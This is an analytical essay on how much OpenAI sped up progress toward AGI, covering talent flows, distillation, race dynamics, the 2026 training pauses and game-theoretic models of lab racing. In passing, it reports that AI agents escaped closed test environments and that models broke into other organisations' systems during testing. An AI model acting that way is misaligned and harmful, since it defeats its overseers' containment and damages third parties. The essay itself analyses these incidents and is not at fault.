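Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI's most important work first-hand. They included Brown and Mann, the first two names on the GPT-3 paper, and Kaplan and McCandlish, the first two on the scaling-laws paper. OpenAI brought these people together and paid for the experiments they learned from, so on one reading it created its closest competitor. Kaplan was a physics professor before he worked with OpenAI, and Jack Clark, another founder, had been a journalist, so neither was obviously going to start a frontier laboratory.

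Anthropic's founders might also have done similar work without OpenAI. Dario Amodei has said that while working on speech recognition at Baidu, he noticed how steadily models improved with more data and computing. He then went to Google, where he wrote a well-known paper on AI safety with Chris Olah, another future Anthropic co-founder, before either of them joined OpenAI.

Anthropic's founders might still have struggled to get enough computing outside OpenAI. Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI and later worked on language models at Google, has said that Google gave each researcher an allowance of computing, so anyone who wanted one enormous training run had to persuade many colleagues to give up theirs. This account comes from a former competitor and describes one company, but it fits Google's failure to build its own GPT-3. The founders could have met elsewhere, and perhaps had the same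 ideas, but still waited years for permission to spend millions of dollars on a single model. The first reading therefore seems more convincing about when Anthropic's work happened, though not about whether its founders would have worked on AI at all.

Researchers also take knowledge to companies that already exist. Fortune (2025) reported that by December 2025 dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had left for Thinking Machines or for Meta's new Superintelligence Labs. Meta made one of ChatGPT's creators, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of the new group. By early September 2026 Meta still hadn't set a record on the Epoch index, so hiring people who know how to build a leading model doesn't quickly produce one.

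Staff also move to OpenAI. Zoph and another founder of Thinking Machines, Luke Metz, returned in January 2026, and Sutskever had originally come from Google. If OpenAI closed, far more of its staff would join rivals at once. The rivals would gain what those people already knew, but not what OpenAI would have discovered later.

### Training on another model's answers

A rival can also learn from OpenAI without hiring anyone, by training on its models' answers. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, for less than $500. They trained the smallest version of LLaMA on these examples for less than $100 more and called the result Alpaca. In a small blind comparison, judges preferred Alpaca 90 times and the OpenAI model 89 times.

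Alpaca was less capable than that suggests. Two months later, researchers at Berkeley found that models trained this way imitated ChatGPT's confident style, which impressed human raters, but did little to close the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that their training examples didn't cover. A rival that only copied answers still needed a strong model to start with.

Copying a model works better when rivals can see the reasoning behind its answers. DeepSeek used its R1 model to help produce about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions, and trained smaller models on them. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 73% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same starting model. OpenAI denied rivals the most useful material for copying o1 when it hid the model's full reasoning.

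OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. DeepSeek has since said that it didn't do so deliberately, though the web text it used may have included answers from OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't check either claim. In February 2026, Anthropic similarly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

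If Anthropic is right, Chinese developers already use Claude, so they would still have a source of answers to copy if OpenAI closed. Copying alone also cannot explain how any developer takes the lead. It therefore matters a good deal to how far behind the followers are, but probably does little to speed up Anthropic or Google.

### Whether an earlier product means an earlier AGI

*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (Karnofsky, 2023) lists ways to reduce the danger from AI, including a successful AI lab that is careful about safety. In June 2023 a commenter objected that such a company makes everyone else hurry, and gave Anthropic as an example. They guessed that over about nine months Anthropic had caused two significant product features that wouldn't otherwise have existed, and had brought transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the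 industrial revolution) forward by three to five months. They guessed this mostly because they thought OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without Anthropic. Such estimates depend on what would have happened otherwise, which also makes ChatGPT's effect hard to estimate.

A user called simeon_c, who may be the same person, later made a similar guess that Claude 3 would bring OpenAI's next models forward by about three months. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company himself.

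Some evidence supports the claim that fear of rivals hurried OpenAI. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in February 2023 that some OpenAI executives had worried that another company would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, so they had staff prepare one based on an older model. That chatbot became ChatGPT. This doesn't show that Anthropic was the rival they had in mind, or how many months earlier OpenAI released a chatbot because of the worry.

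Karnofsky replied that it was a big leap to assume that releasing a product some months earlier would bring transformative AI forward by the same number of months. The commenter thought the number was, if anything, too low, because an early release attracts money, talent and orders for chips, which all speed up later progress. Karnofsky answered that research would have continued if ChatGPT had been released later, and that the leading companies already had enough money to work at nearly full speed for the few months until GPT-4. GPT-4 would then have impressed investors just as much. Politicians would also have noticed AI later, which matters to anyone who hopes that regulation will slow it.

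His best argument is that the demonstrations and investments ChatGPT set off would almost certainly have happened before transformative AI anyway. Bringing all of them forward by three months should therefore bring transformative AI forward by three months at most. The effect could be larger only if the early start permanently changed what came next, for example by drawing in a competitor who would otherwise have stayed out.

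How much of the three months remains depends on what investors respond to. As an invented example, suppose the field did one unit of work a month before the boom, two a month in its first year, and ten a month just before AGI. Now suppose the boom starts twelve months late.

If money and staff can only build up gradually once the boom starts, every later stage also slips by twelve months. The field still does twelve units of work while it waits, which saves about 1.2 months at the end, so AGI arrives 10.8 months late. If investors respond to how capable the models are, spending can return to its old schedule once the boom starts. The field then loses one unit of work a month for twelve months, which takes only 1.2 months to make up at the final pace.

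Karnofsky drew the same contrast and guessed that the truth lies between the extremes. In the two cases, AGI would be delayed by 10% or 90% of any delay in ChatGPT's release. If OpenAI had waited and made GPT-4 its first popular chatbot in March 2023, the boom would have started about three and a half months later, and AGI would arrive between ten days and three months later. If OpenAI had not existed, somebody else would have started the boom 4 to 18 months later, according to the earlier estimate, and AGI would arrive between twelve days and sixteen months later.

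The second range leaves out the effect of losing GPT-4 and everything else OpenAI made. Its upper end also seems too high, since the largest companies could start spending without a gradual build-up. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in one quarter of 2023.

### When the pressure fell on OpenAI

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and by 2 December Altman had told staff that OpenAI was in a "code red", three years after Google's own emergency. He postponed advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse, encouraged staff to change teams temporarily and set up a daily call about improving ChatGPT, according to Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI declares ‘code red’ to improve ChatGPT as Google’s Gemini surges*. An analyst told Fortune (2025) that Google was "a sleeping giant that is now fully awake". OpenAI was still ahead, but less comfortably than before.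 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, while Google's Gemini app had 650 million monthly users.

Goldman (2025) reported that Altman also told staff that a new reasoning model would come out the following week and that it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI must therefore have built most of that model before the emergency, so Google's release may have sped up the launch but can hardly have given the model its capability.

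Visible haste at an AI company is weak evidence of faster progress towards AGI, because an emergency can take effort away from research. In their code reds, Google moved researchers onto products and OpenAI moved staff onto making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. These changes win customers, whose payments fund later research, but they don't directly bring AGI closer. OpenAI also postponed advertising, which delayed a source of money for chips.

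Microsoft backed OpenAI partly from fear of Google, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT partly from fear of its rivals, and Google then rushed to respond. If any leading company would make the others hurry in this way, most of the pressure would remain after OpenAI closed, because Anthropic and Google would still worry about each other. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, made a related argument in a 2025 interview with Wiblin. He expected that if Anthropic dropped out, its competitors would be pleased and would see a better chance of winning. His job gives him a reason to believe this, but the argument seems at least as plausible for OpenAI, whose rivals would also gain its customers.

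The 2023 commenter was writing when there were fewer competitors. They thought that without Anthropic, OpenAI could have relaxed after ChatGPT and again after GPT-4, since no other company had deployed anything comparable. A company's first serious competitor makes a large difference, and the next probably makes less. OpenAI's rivals now have several competitors, so the pressure OpenAI adds today probably doesn't bring AGI forward by many months.

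Before ChatGPT, Google had no competitor that it saw as a serious threat, and it kept LaMDA from the public. Without OpenAI, Google might have kept waiting until another company had a success on ChatGPT's scale.

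## What happened when OpenAI slowed down in 2026

Between August and October 2026, OpenAI held back parts of its work after its agents had broken out of closed test environments. If rivals depend heavily on OpenAI for ideas or pressure, they should have slowed down too; otherwise, they should have carried on and perhaps overtaken it. The pauses are the most direct test available of how the field progresses without OpenAI, but they were probably too small to give a clear answer.

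### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It still began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the large run restarted.

In the wider September pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and running them with access to tools. It resumed on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which means it began on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber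 Incidents* dates the incident behind the pause to 2 September, probably an error for 20 September. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access, so it may still be working a little more slowly than before.

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, during the pause, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company had planned to release the model in October. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned for a new flagship.

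### What the others did

| Date | OpenAI | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | | xAI releases Grok 4.6 |
| 18 August | Announces the two-week pause in reinforcement learning | |
| 28 August | Restarts its largest reinforcement learning run | |
| 31 August | | Anthropic says it has paused some of its riskier training for several weeks |
| 1 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 3 September | Begins to release GPT-6 Astra | |
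| 15 September | | Zuckerberg says Meta delayed a model, Muse, over safety and security |
| 20 September | Begins the wider pause | |
| 22 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | Shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 30 September | | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon |
| 1 October | Resumes training | |
| 9 November | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 10–18 November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Google releases three more Gemini 4 models |
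| 30 November | | Anthropic announces that it has delayed its next pretraining |

Google seems to have slowed down least. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The last of them, Neon, was claimed to rank first on an index of coding agents. Chinese developers also kept releasing models. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that they released 16 in a single month around the time of the American calls for restraint. An engineer who worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models rejected slowing down because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

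Meta and Anthropic held some work back, but both had found that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, so they had reasons for caution that were independent of OpenAI's example. Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. A company could also pause one activity while continuing others. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5.1 the day after it described its own pause. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing their most advanced models, explaining that they meant to slow the work rather than stop it.

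### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic announced its largest step in Amodei's essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. According to Freedom Bunker, it has also paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse.

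Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". This mostly fits the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Of the OpenAI models that set a record on the index, only GPT-4 and o3 led for more than six months. A six-week delay is about two fifths of the median lead, which is 103 days. But these figures cover only public models, and Amodei can see at most one company's unreleased models.

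Anthropic will probably lose less than the full six weeks. Amodei says in a footnote that smaller-scale work continues and will recover some, but far from all, of the lost time, according to Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Researchers can test ideas on small models while the large training run waits. But the company has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and is moving more than 100 others, so some of the people who might have done that work are busy.

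Anthropic has also begun to bar any new model that advances the frontier from helping to build later models for its first 14 days, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it speeds up work on the next one. How much this delays progress depends on how much each model speeds up research. If, hypothetically, a new model made researchers 10% faster than the old one did, a 14-day wait would delay progress by a little over one day, and a 90-day wait by about eight. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would delay progress by 45 days.

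### Whether the frontier slowed

Public scores show no sign of a slowdown. The best score on the Epoch index was 162.5 when Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 167 in September, and the best public models had reached about 174 by late November. The best score rose by 4.5 points in the 86 days before Astra's release and by about 7 in the three months after it. Epoch AI's usual figure of 14 points a year is about 3.5 points every three months. Both rises are above that pace, but the scores are too uncertain to make much of the difference between them.

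A real slowdown could easily be too small to see in those figures. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If every developer in the world had stopped completely for that long, the index would have ended up only about one point lower, assuming growth of 14 points a year, or two points lower at that autumn's faster rate. Both differences are smaller than the error on a single top model's score, which is about three points.

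The expected effect is even smaller because some work continued. The August pause covered one kind of training on one group of models, and even in September OpenAI's staff could keep preparing data, writing code and studying earlier results. Much of the delayed training probably just had to start later, with better preparation.

Release dates also make the effects of the slowdown harder to see, because a model can be months old when it comes out. OpenAI must have done most of the work on Astra before August, so any effect of the summer's pauses would appear in models that came out in November or later. Any effect of Anthropic's delay would appear in 2027 at the earliest, because the delayed training starts that January.

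Other things also changed that autumn. According to WPXI, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. If OpenAI's rivals were speeding up for that reason, losing some help from OpenAI could have held them back without causing a visible fall in their pace.

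Google is the best available comparison, since it seems to have paused least. In October its best model was roughly three or four months behind OpenAI's. If OpenAI had lost all 25 days of progress and Google none, Google would have closed about a quarter of that gap. A gain that small is hard to distinguish from the chance timing of model releases.

The pauses are weakest as evidence of how much rivals learn from OpenAI, which is what matters most for the date of AGI. Rivals still had access to OpenAI's products, papers and departing staff. They could study Astra from September, and they couldn't have seen the training that OpenAI paused anyway. Only the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra withheld something from them, and for less than seven weeks. So a rival that got most of its ideas from OpenAI would have behaved much the same that autumn as one that got none.

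OpenAI interrupted its most advanced training twice and was still about level with Anthropic at the top of the Epoch index in November. A leader can apparently pause for a few weeks without falling behind, at least when its nearest rival is also holding back.

### One laboratory's restraint in Gan's model

Economists have tried to work out what rivals would do if one laboratory slowed down for much longer. Gan models three evenly matched laboratories in the last stretch before AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capabilities research. A higher share helps it reach that point sooner and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would leave every laboratory with nothing.

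Racing pays because a laboratory that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier and adds only to its own third of the danger. Gan expresses this as a hurdle, the amount by which one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a laboratory will accept it:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ is how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning. With three laboratories, r at 0.25%, π at one half and κ at 7.5%, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. If the industry chose one speed for every laboratory, the hurdle would be just the discount rate, 0.25% a month, because some laboratory wins the prize whatever the speed.

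The racing laboratories therefore put 50% of their computing into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the best common rule, they put in 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% risk.

Gan also calculates what happens if only one laboratory adopts a low share and the other two respond in their own best interest. The next table gives the results, along with months that aren't in Gan's comparison but follow from the paper's formula for arrival dates. With these inputs, the formula is 2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/x), where x is the percentage of its computing a laboratory puts into capability research and T is the number of months it takes.

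| Restrained share | Rivals' share | Months to first arrival, one laboratory restrained | Months, all restrained | Risk, one restrained | Risk, all restrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 20.1 | 69 | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 | 33.1 | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 | 28.2 | 68% | 52% |

Gan estimates that a limit adopted by one laboratory alone reduces risk by 27% to 30% as much as the same limit would if it bound everyone. Acting alone is far less effective at delaying the end of the period. Even if the laboratory almost stops for good, the others get there only about two months later, which is 4% of the delay from a limit on everyone.

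The two figures differ so much because the restrained laboratory removes its own part of the danger whatever its rivals do. In the top row, about four fifths of the fall in total hazard comes from that laboratory nearly stopping, and the rest comes from its rivals slowing down. Someone could therefore agree that, on these assumptions, OpenAI's restraint would make the world noticeably safer, and still expect it to have almost no effect on when AGI arrives.

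Rivals slow down because a laboratory with one fewer serious competitor already expects a larger share of the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. But when one of N laboratories takes only a small step back, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory would keep without winning it, and they speed up if it is worth less. For three laboratories the threshold is three times, exactly the ratio Gan assumes, so a small step back doesn't change the rivals' pace. For four laboratories the threshold is eight times.

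### What Gan puts in

Most of the numbers in the model are inputs. The 75% risk, the three companies and the 18 months come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan assumes the 50% research share, then sets κ at the value that makes three laboratories choose it. He therefore assumes that laboratories race and calculates how strong the competition would have to be to explain it. He also assumes the prize's share of industry value, the discount rate, the growth of computing power and the square-root link between computing and research speed.

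The direction of the main results doesn't change if the period lasts 36 months instead of 18. But if it lasts less than about 13 months, or if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ makes laboratories settle on 50%. Many AI researchers would put the risk below that. Gan cites surveys in which their median estimates are between 5% and 10%, though those surveys didn't ask specifically about a full-speed race.

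Each laboratory in this model works alone, so the two-month delay doesn't include what rivals would lose by having less of OpenAI's work to study. It measures only the loss of competitive pressure, and two months is fairly small for that.

Gan also has results for a field with only two laboratories, which is closer to OpenAI closing than to OpenAI slowing down. Two racing laboratories put 11% of their computing into research and take 27.7 months, almost ten months longer than three. Most of that difference comes from how the model divides up the danger, rather than from the loss of a third competitor's pressure. Gan splits a fixed amount of danger equally among the laboratories, so when one disappears, each of the others becomes responsible for half of it instead of a third and has more reason to be careful. If each laboratory's research instead stays as dangerous as it was, a version Gan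 also considers, the same equations give about 20 months for two laboratories.

### When firms can pace themselves

Each laboratory in Gan's model chooses its speed once, so it can't adjust to what its rivals do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, anywhere between a standstill and full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional readiness, rises steadily but more slowly than the capability of a firm at full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

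The result depends mainly on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing can't last, because each firm would do better to hold back. In between, the firms may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. No government is involved, and the result holds even if both firms care only about their profits.

A simplified case shows where the numbers come from. Let m be the yearly rate at which both firms' profits grow if they race side by side, g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, r the discount rate and h the yearly rate of disaster above the threshold, assumed constant. Starting at the threshold with a current profit of 1, racing for ever is worth 1/(r − m + h) to each firm, and keeping exactly to the threshold is worth 1/(r − gm). Keeping to the threshold is worth more if

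h > (1 − g)m

If racing would raise profits by 4% a year and safety advances at half of full speed, both firms do better by pacing themselves once the danger is above 2% a year. The risk in Gan's example is much higher. But a danger above 2% only makes the bargain attractive to both firms. For the bargain to hold, each firm must also have no reason to break it.

In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, a firm that is behind always races. The firm in front advances to a chosen distance above the threshold and then waits until either safety or its rival catches up. The two stop together only once they are level and not too far above the threshold. So a leader's pause followed by a burst of releases from Google is compatible with companies being able to pace themselves. It would count against that only if Google drew level and then kept going.

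Secrecy makes such restraint harder to keep up. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose progress becomes visible only after a delay. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat. OpenAI waited 22 days after resuming training to tell the public, twice as long as the pause had lasted. A competitor that relied on public announcements to match OpenAI's pause would have stayed idle for three weeks after OpenAI resumed.

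This game has only two firms, while the industry has at least three at the frontier and a group of Chinese developers close behind. Nobody in the industry can tell where the safety threshold is, either. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms could keep pacing themselves once each expected the other to, but they don't explain how the firms would come to expect it.

### Whether a pause is catching

Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company would achieve little. It said such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" but would not bring about the wider deliberation it thought was missing (The Deep View, quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Gan's figures support Anthropic's argument as far as timing goes.

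The counterargument is that a leader who stops changes what others think is possible. Fudenberg and Koh report that after Amodei's first essay on pacing in September, Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on ways to pace development. Six companies then signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. Gan expects the accord to leave the race unchanged because it doesn't limit the speed of development.

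Companies did copy one another on a measure that takes them little time. When Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, OpenAI promised the same. But Mowshowitz thinks neither company has fully kept its promise, because both want to protect their trade secrets.

There is much less evidence of influence on speed. Anthropic's delay came ten weeks after OpenAI's September pause began, and Amodei attributed it to Anthropic's own need for better security and alignment, though he also presented it as an example for others. In a footnote to his essay, he adds that a company can pull its rivals towards better practices even when it isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. If he is right, either of the two leading companies could exert this kind of influence, not only OpenAI.

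Investors may object less to delays than AI companies suppose. Anthropic had been a listed company for less than two weeks when it announced the delay, and its shares rose by 15.9% that day, according to WPXI. This is only one example, and a single day's trading in a newly listed share proves little. Investors may also have thought a six-week delay was too short to matter.

A pause could also slow developers who don't take part in it. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published by ChinaTalk, compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind American companies and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. If American companies kept each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from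 it, and the real gap might not shrink.

That argument concerns American companies as a group. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, anyone who wanted a new model to study still had Claude Opus 5.5, which had come out six days earlier. Followers would run short of models to learn from only if the other leading companies held theirs back too. Anthropic has put new frontier releases on hold, but Google has announced nothing comparable.
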